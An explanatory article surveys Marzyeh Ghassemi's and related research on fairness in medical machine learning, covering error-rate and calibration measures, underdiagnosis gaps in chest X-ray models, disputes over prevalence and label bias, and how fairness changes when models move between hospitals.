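# Marzyeh Ghassemi on fairness, robustness and safe deployment of AI in healthcare

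## Ghassemi's research and the basic measures of fairness

Marzyeh Ghassemi is a computer scientist who studies what happens when hospitals use machine learning to help decide how to treat patients. Machine learning programs work out their own rules from examples. Ghassemi is an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in both the electrical engineering and computer science department and an institute for medical engineering. Her research group, Healthy ML, measures how much more often medical AI makes mistakes for some patients than for others.

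In her doctoral work, *Representation learning in multi-dimensional clinical timeseries for risk and event prediction*, Ghassemi (2017) used clinical notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die, and vital signs to predict when patients would go on and come off vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. She recalls in MIT News' *Improving health, one machine learning system at a time* that the habit at the time was to use all the available data and trust the model to find what mattered. Then Leo Celi, an MIT research scientist on her thesis committee, asked whether she had checked how the models performed for patients of different genders, insurance types and self-reported races. She checked and found gaps. She says in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The downside of machine learning in health care* that until then she had not realised that "health disparities would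 translate directly to model disparities".

In 2018 Ghassemi joined the University of Toronto as its first joint hire in computational medicine, and in 2021 she returned to MIT. Her research group, Healthy ML, describes its goal as machine learning for health that is "robust, private and fair". Those aims can conflict. Differentially private training limits how much any one patient's record can alter a model. The group found that applying it naively also reduces the influence of minority groups on the model's predictions, according to *Marzyeh Ghassemi*, a profile by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

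### How a clinical model is made, and where unequal care enters

To build a clinical model, developers gather past records or images and label each one, for example "died in hospital" or "has pneumonia". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs as close to the labels as it can. The finished model usually gives each new patient a risk score between 0 and 1. A hospital cannot act on a score of 0.37 alone, so someone sets a decision threshold. The model flags patients above it and clears those below it. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms. This process is broadly the same for simple statistical formulas and large language models. Ghassemi told the Boston broadcaster GBH in *Here's how the data fed into medical AI can help or hurt health care* (2026) that her concerns cover every kind of deep model, including language models.

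*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2020), a review with Ghassemi as last author, divides machine learning in health care into five stages: problem selection, data collection, outcome definition, algorithm development, and what happens after deployment. Unequal treatment can start before data collection, because funding influences which diseases researchers work on. Sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients and cystic fibrosis in white patients. Both are genetic disorders of similar severity, yet the US National Institutes of Health gave cystic fibrosis 3.4 times as much money per affected person.

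Data collection determines which patients a model can learn from. One model for predicting acute kidney injury, developed from a dataset of 703,782 adults, performed very well overall but worse on women, who made up only 6.38% of the training data. Canada and France do not record race and ethnicity in their national health databases, so researchers cannot use those databases alone to check for racial or ethnic gaps in performance. Health records also reflect the care patients receive, not just their health. Chen and colleagues cite a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. If two groups get different care for the same illness, their records will differ, and a model will learn from that difference.

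The next choice is the label, which usually records somebody's decision about the patient, even though it looks like a fact. Women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) and receive delayed care as a result, so a label drawn from clinical notes may be less accurate for women than for men. When the same condition gets labelled differently in different groups, researchers call it an annotation shift. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, object more broadly to the field's habit of treating data and labels as objective truths, and link the complexity of health data to a long history of discrimination.

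A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Some US health systems used a model to choose patients for a care-management programme for people with serious needs. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs as a proxy for future need. Cost depends on money and access to care as well as on illness, and the model did not select Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it selected. Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would have had this fault. Chen and colleagues suggest a different label, such as the number of chronic conditions a patient has.

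Training can also cause problems, because the usual objective is to minimise average error, and an average can almost completely hide a small group's errors. Suppose a model errs on 10% of men and 30% of women, and women are 6.38% of the data, as in the kidney example. The overall error rate is then 11.3%, only slightly above the rate for men. Developers can instead minimise the error of the worst-served group. Choosing between these objectives is a judgement about whose errors count, even though it looks like a technical setting.

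Models also learn shortcuts, which are correlations that help prediction in the training data but have no clinical basis and may fail elsewhere. In a well-known case, models learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Their risk was lower because the hospital treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on such a model to decide who needed less attention could have withdrawn that treatment.

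Using a patient's race as an input carries a related risk. A score for judging whether a woman can safely attempt a vaginal birth after a caesarean predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women because earlier studies had found a correlation with race. The cause of that correlation is poorly understood, and Chen and colleagues warn that including it in the score could worsen existing disparities in maternal deaths.

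Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and it may arise once a hospital starts using the model. It can happen without a change of city or population. In one hospital, models deteriorated significantly after the electronic record system changed. A common form is prevalence shift, in which a condition is more frequent in one hospital or patient group than in another. Developers can check for problems before deployment with an external test set, which comes from a hospital or other source not used in training.

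McCormick (2026), in *Could AI be used to predict pregnancy complications?*, reports that Cassandra Parent, a doctoral student in Ghassemi's group, and her co-authors reviewed more than 800 papers on the subject. Many earlier models relied on specialised data or strict rules about which patients to include, and they performed poorly on patients unlike those in their training data. The team trained its own models on more than 400,000 pregnancies from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health system, and tested them on a smaller dataset from All of Us, a national research project.

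Chen and colleagues recommend that checks continue after deployment, with audits that examine a model's errors group by group instead of relying on one figure for the whole population. They also note that clinicians themselves face little outside auditing, so hospitals have no established routine that a model audit could fit into.

### Error rates, equalized odds and calibration

An audit needs groups to compare and a measure to compare them by. A subgroup is a set of patients who share an attribute, such as sex, age, race or insurance type, or a combination of these. A model that sorts patients into ill and healthy can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

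- The false-negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the model marks negative. When "positive" means ill, these are the ill patients it clears.
- The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model marks positive, here the healthy patients it flags.

"Positive" means only that the label applies. If the label is "no disease found", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy.

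The fairness gap is the difference between two subgroups in whichever error rate matters most for the task. For a tool that decides who can go home without seeing a doctor, the relevant error rate is the share of ill patients it clears. For a tool that sends people to a risky biopsy, false alarms may matter more. A stricter standard, equalized odds, requires both error rates to be equal across groups.

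Many papers report a different figure, the AUC (area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but Chen and colleagues caution that a model with a high AUC can still miss many ill patients at the threshold a hospital uses. It also gives no information about separate groups.

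A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual outcomes, so that 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the condition. Doctors rely on calibration when they read a risk score. A model can be calibrated across all patients and still overstate the risk in one group while understating it in another.

### Why equal error rates can still mislead

A model that meets one of these standards generally cannot meet the others too. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 patients each, and the disease is much more common in group A. The model has the same error rates in both groups: it wrongly clears 20% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy.

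| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 800 | 200 |
| Healthy patients | 200 | 800 |
| Ill patients wrongly cleared (20%) | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared (90%) | 180 | 720 |
| All patients called healthy | 340 | 760 |
| Share of those who are in fact ill | 47% | 5% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, so an ill patient has the same one-in-five chance of being missed in either group. But a patient with a "healthy" result has nearly an even chance of being ill in group A, compared with a 5% chance in group B.

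The reason is easiest to see in odds, the number of ill patients for each healthy one. Before anyone runs the model, the odds are 4 in group A and 0.25 in group B, a sixteenfold difference. A "healthy" result multiplies the odds by the false-negative rate divided by the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears, or 0.2 / 0.9, about 0.22. Because the error rates are equal, this multiplier is the same for both groups. The odds fall to 0.89 in group A and 0.056 in group B, still a sixteenfold difference. The difference disappears only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the model never misses an ill patient.

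Calibration suffers for the same reason. Across both groups, 200 of the 1,100 patients called healthy are ill. A developer could therefore report an 18% risk of illness for such patients, which would be correct for the two groups combined but badly wrong for each one.

Suppose the developer instead makes a "healthy" result equally reliable in both groups, by lowering the share of cleared patients in group A who are actually ill to group B's 5%. If the model still clears 180 healthy patients in group A, it can miss only 10 of that group's 800 ill patients. Its false-negative rate would then be 1.25% in group A and 20% in group B, and ill patients in group B could fairly complain that the model misses them sixteen times as often.

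Someone has to choose which measure to equalise, based on what the tool is for. If a "healthy" result sends a patient home with no further check, the rate of missed illness is the obvious choice. If a doctor will weigh the result against other evidence, its reliability matters at least as much. The doctor could also be told how reliable the result is for each group, but then group membership enters the decision. Chen and colleagues write that the field has yet to answer when, if ever, to use attributes such as race.

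All of these measures also depend on the labels being correct. If doctors overlooked illness in group B, some of its 800 "healthy" patients are ill, and the prevalence and error rates in the table are wrong.

Ghassemi's own early measurements show some of this difficulty. In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (2019), Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi trained a simple model on notes from 25,879 intensive-care stays to predict death in hospital, and another on 4,214 psychiatric notes to predict readmission within 30 days. The intensive-care model reached an AUC of 0.84 from the notes alone. It erred more often for women than for men, and much more often for publicly insured patients than for privately insured ones. In the smaller psychiatric dataset, only the difference by insurance was statistically significant, but there the model erred more often for privately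 insured patients.

That study measured the overall error rate, which counts missed cases and false alarms together. In the invented example, the overall error rate is 18% in group A and 12% in group B, even though equalized odds holds. A gap in overall error can therefore come from a difference in prevalence alone. That may explain part of the reversal, because in both datasets the outcome was more common in the insurance group with more errors. Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi report those baseline differences but suggest that the notes are more useful for prediction in the group that uses each kind of care more regularly. That is hard to reconcile with the higher error rates they found for those same patients. Separating the two kinds of error removes much of the ambiguity, and the chest X-ray study that Ghassemi's group published in 2021 did this by counting the ill patients whom a model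 classified as healthy.

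## Chest X-ray models that miss disease more often in some groups

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), with Ghassemi as last author, compared how often X-ray models miss disease in different groups of patients. The concern was triage, where software sorts X-rays before a doctor looks at them. If the software names the wrong disease, the patient still reaches a clinician who can correct the mistake, but a sick patient it labels healthy moves down the queue and may get no treatment.

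The researchers used three public datasets: MIMIC-CXR, with 371,858 images from a Boston hospital; CheXpert, with 223,648 from Stanford; and ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network with 121 layers, on each dataset and another on all three combined (707,626 images). The networks received the images but not the patients' sex, age, race or insurance type.

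The labels came from software that extracts diseases from radiologists' written reports. An image got the no-finding label if the software marked none of the listed diseases as positive. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the researchers treated "uncertain" as negative, so an X-ray whose only finding was a possible pneumonia could count as healthy. They used one decision threshold for all patients, chosen to give the best F1 score. That score combines the share of true cases a model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Their main measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy.

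The models performed well on average, with AUCs from 0.805 to 0.859. But in MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The team had race and insurance type only for this dataset. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the pooled data.

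The models often missed disease at even higher rates in patients who belonged to two of these groups. They missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates. In a later paper, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), underdiagnosis rates differed by 26 percentage points on MIMIC-CXR and 12 on CheXpert between the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and race. Pretraining on synthetic images cut both gaps by about a fifth.

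The NIH dataset had a different pattern, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. Its test set had only 37 no-finding images from patients over 80, so chance may explain part of this. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying. And the NIH list of diseases is different, so "no finding" does not mean quite the same thing there.

### Why a difference in prevalence can look like bias

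Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with higher rates of underdiagnosis had lower rates of overdiagnosis (healthy patients called ill). If the models were simply less accurate for those groups, both errors should have been more common. The researchers concluded that the models erred selectively towards "healthy" for under-served patients. Doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups, such as Black patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so the researchers warned that models could amplify a bias already present in care.

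The pattern rules out pure noise but does not establish the cause. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) pointed out in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that prevalence shift between groups would also move both error rates in this way.

Suppose, for example, that a model calls a patient healthy when the probability of health is above 50%, and that the image reveals the patient's group. If 10% of patients in group A are healthy, evidence from the rest of the image must favour health by more than 9 to 1 for the model to call a patient healthy. If 20% are healthy in group B, the evidence only has to favour health by more than 4 to 1.

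Now let the images come in three kinds, equally informative in both groups:

- Clear images come from 60% of healthy patients and 5% of ill ones, so they favour health by 12 to 1.
- Borderline images come from 30% of healthy patients and 5% of ill ones, so they favour health by 6 to 1.
- Abnormal images come from the remaining 10% of healthy patients and 90% of ill ones.

Every label is correct. With 1,000 patients in each group, the results are as follows.

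| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 100 | 200 |
| Ill patients | 900 | 800 |
| Images the model calls healthy | Clear only | Clear and borderline |
| Ill patients wrongly cleared | 45 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 40 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| Share of "healthy" results that are wrong | 43% | 31% |

Group B has twice the underdiagnosis rate and a quarter of the overdiagnosis rate, even though no patient was mislabelled. The last row also fits the 2021 results, in which a "healthy" result was more often right for women and younger patients, even though the models missed a larger share of the ill patients in those groups.

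In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) give a general theory of when error rates differ between groups. If a disease looks the same in every group and only its frequency differs, a model that cannot use group membership will have equal error rates across groups, while the most accurate possible model that can use it will generally have unequal ones.

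The real datasets meet the main condition. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 have the no-finding label, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40, with the exact figures depending on race. X-ray models can also detect age. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) removed most of the easily readable demographic information from such models, and the age gaps in underdiagnosis shrank, as the prevalence explanation predicts.

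### Faulty labels and confounding

The disparity may come from annotation shift as well as prevalence shift. If doctors overlook disease more often in one group, a model trained on their labels may classify the same shadow on a lung as disease in other groups but not in that one. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that developers can correct for prevalence shift by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds, but that annotation shift probably requires experts to relabel the images.

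They also doubt that the 2021 study could have detected this problem. The researchers split each dataset at random, so the test labels shared any bias in the training labels. A model that reproduced the doctors' mistakes would match those labels and might look fair. If the test labels are reliable enough to show that the measured gaps are real harm, then the training labels, which came from the same source, should be reliable too, and the model had no mislabelling to learn.

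This dilemma is slightly oversimplified. The underdiagnosis rate counts only patients labelled as ill. Those labels could be mostly right even if many no-finding labels are wrong, because a doctor is more likely to overlook disease than to report disease that isn't there. The 2021 figures may therefore be fair estimates for patients whose illness a doctor recognised, while leaving out those whose illness everyone missed.

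Errors by the labelling software are easier to check, and Ghassemi's group did so. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, so these errors do not readily explain the gaps between those groups. Accuracy did differ by age, but it was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80, so the errors do not explain why models miss more disease in the young. However, the radiologist saw only the reports and could not have spotted disease that the original doctor had missed.

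Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised another objection, that researchers must account for other differences between the groups before blaming a gap on race or sex. Age is an obvious candidate, since Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than Asian and white patients in CheXpert, and two to five years younger in MIMIC-CXR.

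In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested how much such differences matter. They set a threshold at which 20% of ill patients overall would be called healthy. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The rates for all groups moved close to 20%, and in CheXpert the gap seemed to disappear.

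This result is more direct evidence for confounding than for the prevalence explanation. In the invented example, changing the number of healthy patients in the test set would not change the 5% and 10% rates, because each rate is a share of the ill patients only. To close the gap, resampling must have changed the ages or the mix of diseases among the ill patients in the test set. The mix matters because some diseases are harder to detect. In the 2021 study, lung lesions were more common among underdiagnosed patients than among ill patients overall, and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was less common.

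Resampling did not remove every gap. The models still detected pleural effusion less often in Black patients. In CheXpert, they were also worse at distinguishing Black patients with the condition from those without it, which changing the decision threshold cannot fix.

### The authors' reply and the choice of threshold

The 2021 authors published a reply to both critiques. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis: Uncert(AI)n*, a news item in the magazine *The Pathologist*, that they agreed with several points, particularly on prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to produce the no-finding labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models. This claim is more modest than the original suggestion that the models amplify bias in care.

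In the original paper, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a group whose illnesses are missed more often is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. In the invented example, an ill patient in group B is twice as likely to be missed, even though the labels are correct. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences for patients could be just as bad, but they are concerned that nobody can choose the right remedy without knowing the cause.

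More recent evidence points to the shared threshold as the main source of the racial gaps. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, tested 117 chest X-ray models for 13 findings on data from two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, so the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in every group. But false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases. The results were similar for models built on networks that the team had trained on racially balanced data, and even for a network with random weights.

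Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers check each group's threshold before retraining a model. The 2021 paper had already listed three problems with separate thresholds: small groups provide too little data to set one reliably, the number of thresholds multiplies with each added attribute, and self-reported race is not always consistent. Catching more disease in a group this way also causes more false alarms. To bring group B's underdiagnosis rate down to 5%, the model would have to stop clearing borderline images, so it would catch 40 more ill patients but also flag 60 more healthy ones.

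Equalising error rates during training may be worse, since Zhang and colleagues found that methods which achieved this did so by reducing performance for every group. A less intrusive option is to adjust for something other than race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

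### A foundation model compared with radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, repeated the investigation with a newer kind of model. Ghassemi was not an author. They mainly tested CheXzero, which other researchers had trained on MIMIC-CXR images paired with their original reports, without disease labels. To test an image for pneumonia, the team compared how closely it matched the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". They added PadChest, with 160,736 images from Spain, and VinDr, with 5,323 from Vietnam, to the three datasets from 2021.

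On MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was again higher for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. The team looked at 48 findings in PadChest. The gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of them and reached 24 points for multiple nodules. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48. Some of these figures must be based on very few patients. Tracheostomy tubes, for example, had an age gap of 100 points but appear in only 163 images.

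The paper's new step was to compare the model with three board-certified radiologists, who read the same 666 CheXpert images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions, but its fairness gaps were much larger for all three. The evidence that the model had larger gaps is more convincing than the precision reported for them. About 5% of CheXpert images come from Black patients, so a test set with the same make-up would have around 36 such images, and fewer with any one disease. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are far smaller than so few images can support. They probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images.

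Yang and colleagues also measured demographic encoding, the information about age, sex or race that can be recovered from a model's internal representation of an image. They trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's representations of 480 images and asked three radiologists to judge the same attributes by eye. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race.

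Yang and colleagues suggest that this encoding may drive the underdiagnosis gaps, but the classifier's result does not establish this. Glocker and colleagues had run the same kind of test on CheXpert with a network trained only on everyday photographs, which therefore could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. That network also reached 0.78 for Black patients.

The 2025 study answers some of the earlier objections. Radiologists or other trained physicians labelled about 45,000 of its test images, so errors by labelling software cannot explain the gaps on those images. Four of the five datasets come from hospitals that supplied no training images to CheXzero, so the test data do not simply repeat the training data's bias. Annotation shift remains possible, because the model learned from reports that doctors wrote. CheXzero was trained without extracted labels, so it should have smaller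 gaps than a conventional model if those labels were the main problem. Its gaps were smaller on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger on the other four datasets.

The study does not rule out the prevalence explanation. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in prevalence between groups in MIMIC-CXR, and they did not match patients by age or disease as Glocker and colleagues had done. The radiologists' smaller gaps show that large ones are not inevitable for these patients, but the prevalence explanation also predicts smaller gaps for radiologists. If they read the images without patient details and could not tell age or race by eye, they could not have applied a different standard to each group.

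## What happens when the hospital or the patient's wording changes

CheXzero is one of many models whose internal representations reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, including Ghassemi, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they remained accurate on external test sets.

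The team largely failed to find out how the models predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which show bone, made little difference. One ninth of an X-ray usually worked almost as well as the whole image, and predictions stayed better than chance even when the team shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels. Because the information is spread so widely, developers cannot simply crop or blur it out.

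This may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* covers echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient populations.

Gichoya and her co-authors saw a risk that a model could use race in a diagnosis while clinicians looking at the same image have no way to notice. They wrote that recognising race is not itself the problem.

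### Fairness at the training hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues, with Ghassemi as last author, studied whether diagnostic models use such information and whether a fair model stays fair at another hospital. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset, one for each combination of four labels (no finding, pleural effusion, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts.

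One of the six methods was ordinary training, and two gave more weight to poorly served or under-represented groups. Two were adversarial, meaning that a second network tried to guess the patient's group from the first network's representation, and training penalised the first network whenever the guess succeeded. The last averaged the model's parameters over the course of training.

As in the CheXzero study, the team measured demographic encoding by training a simple classifier on each finished model's internal representation and calculating its AUC. The fairness gap was the difference in underdiagnosis rates for the no-finding label and the difference in false-negative rates for the three diseases.

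Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for the no-finding label and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for collapsed lung and sex, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This fits the idea that models use demographics as shortcuts, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it. The prevalence explanation also predicts the correlation, since it too requires a model to tell the groups apart.

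Like Glocker and colleagues, the team balanced the test images by age, race and disease prevalence. Some gaps shrank but others remained, so they concluded that prevalence was not the only cause. Rebalancing test images cannot undo different standards that a model learned in training.

Debiasing worked well at the training hospital. Models trained the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some debiased models closed that gap while keeping a similar AUC.

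For the no-finding label, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations from −0.45 for sex and race together to −0.85 for age. They also had worse F1 scores. The calibration result is expected, because equal calibration generally conflicts with equal error rates when disease rates differ between groups. A doctor using one of the debiased models would have to interpret the same risk score differently for a young patient and an old one.

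### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on images from five other datasets, collected in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. When the models predicted effusion, their fairness gaps between age groups in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. When they predicted collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and positive but weak in another three. In those eight combinations, a developer who checked fairness only at the training hospital would have learned little about fairness elsewhere or been misled.

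To find where a new gap comes from, the team split it into parts:

new gap = old gap + (change for group 1 − change for group 2)

Each change is the group's error rate at the new hospital minus its rate at the old one. The gap stays the same if both groups' error rates rise by the same amount, and grows if one group's rate rises more.

In the paper's main example, a model trained on CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, to predict the no-finding label was then applied to MIMIC-CXR. The underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which added 3.1 points to the gap. Yang and colleagues report a starting gap of −0.1 and a final gap of 3.2, with women worse off. These figures add up if the starting gap is men minus women, meaning women began 0.1 points worse off. If it is women minus men, the final gap should be 3.0. Either way, almost all of the final gap came from the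 move, and an audit at Stanford would have found no significant gap.

The formula is true by definition, so it shows which group the move harmed more but not why. It is still useful to a hospital, which could respond by collecting more local images of women.

### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

Developers often have to choose a model without any data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for doing so. They first discarded models whose overall AUC fell too far below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to pick one of the remaining models using Boston data alone, and compared that model's fairness gap with that of the fairest model they could have picked in hindsight. They repeated this for 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute.

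On average, the team got fairer results outside Boston by picking the model that encoded the least demographic information than by picking the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. The best training method was one of the adversarial ones, which remove this information.

A likely reason is that a small gap can arise in two ways. The model may use the signs of disease in the same way for everyone, or it may still use age or race but make errors that happen to cancel out at the training hospital. For example, a model might treat signs of youth as evidence against an enlarged heart, while debiasing has made it more likely to diagnose the condition in young patients by just enough to compensate. A new scanner or a different mix of patients could change one of these effects without the other, and the gap would reopen. A model with little information about age has fewer such effects that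 need to cancel out.

The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the evidence for the rule, probably because it comes from comparing random resamples, as in the CheXzero study. The evidence comes from only 42 settings, which overlap because they reuse the same five datasets.

Yang and colleagues also caution that when an attribute helps cause a disease, as sex does in breast cancer, a model should use it to the extent that it matters. They add that a fair model does not guarantee fair outcomes for patients.

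### The case against removing demographic information

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, make a more basic objection. Two of them, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker, had also co-written the 2022 critique of the underdiagnosis study. They prove that removing demographic information cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The argument has three steps:

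1. Removal is effective only if an ordinary model would have encoded the information. An ideal model would do so only if the information helped it predict the training labels, beyond what the signs of disease already reveal.
2. Removal is harmless only if the information does not help to predict the test labels.
3. If the two datasets have the same distribution, the information cannot help in one and be useless in the other.

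Real networks do not fully satisfy the first step, since Glocker's earlier test recovered race even from a network trained only on everyday photographs. But the practical conclusion still holds, because withholding useful information from a model should not improve its predictions on more data of the same kind.

Jones and colleagues checked this with 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and eye images. When training and test data matched, removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups. They then biased the training data against one group and tested the models on unaltered data. Removal helped the disadvantaged group when the bias affected how disease looked in the images and the images clearly revealed group membership. It helped little when the bias was in prevalence or labelling. When group membership was hard to detect, removal substantially reduced accuracy for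 both groups.

The proof does not contradict the 2024 selection rule, because that rule concerns hospitals whose data differ from the training data. The papers also use different measures. Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy, while Yang and colleagues ranked models by the gap between groups, which can shrink without any patient getting a better diagnosis.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether removal would help with chest X-rays. Removal did best when images clearly revealed attributes such as age, sex and race, as chest X-rays do. But the main suspected causes in the underdiagnosis dispute were prevalence shift and annotation shift, and removal did little against either. Jones and colleagues concede that artificial biases may not behave like real ones. Error rates for each group at new hospitals, with and without removal, would be better evidence than the gap alone.

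Developers can also add data instead of removing information. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator and added its synthetic X-rays to the CheXpert training data. On the external NIH dataset, the average AUC rose by 5.2% and the AUC gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%, both in relative terms. The team could not check race there because the dataset does not record it. Because they measured the gap in AUC, error rates at a shared decision threshold could still be unequal.

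### Helping groups that nobody has identified

Many debiasing methods require developers to name the groups they want to protect. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, including Ghassemi, point out that the relevant groups may be unknown or may change, as they did when new variants and vaccines appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. One standard method minimises the worst group's error. They prove that there is always some group whose omission means this method either offers no advantage over ordinary training or can increase that group's errors.

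Their alternative, called MARLA, looks for patterns in the model's mistakes:

1. Developers train an ordinary model on 80% of the training data.
2. They run it on the other 20% and note the probability it gives to each patient's correct label. The lower the probability, the more weight that patient gets.
3. They find the few directions in the model's internal representation along which these heavily weighted patients vary most.
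4. They learn a small correction to the model's outputs that can act only along those directions, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The number of directions is the correction's rank, hence "rank-constrained". The limit matters because a freer correction could change the model in ways unrelated to its mistakes. On CheXpert, accuracy for the worst-served group was 56.4% after retraining the whole final layer, compared with 75.3% for the constrained version.

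The team tested the method on GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, on the intensive-care records in MIMIC-IV, on CheXpert and on four non-medical datasets. The medical results below come from the version that had no information about groups.

| | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, MARLA | Average, ordinary training | Average, MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
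| GRACE | 93.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.3% | 88.6% | 79.6% |

The MIMIC-IV result is the most convincing, because the worst group gained 6 points and the average did not fall. The gain on GRACE is smaller than the variation between training runs. On CheXpert the worst group gained far more, but average accuracy fell by 9 points, and an older method that retrains the final layer did about as well on both measures.

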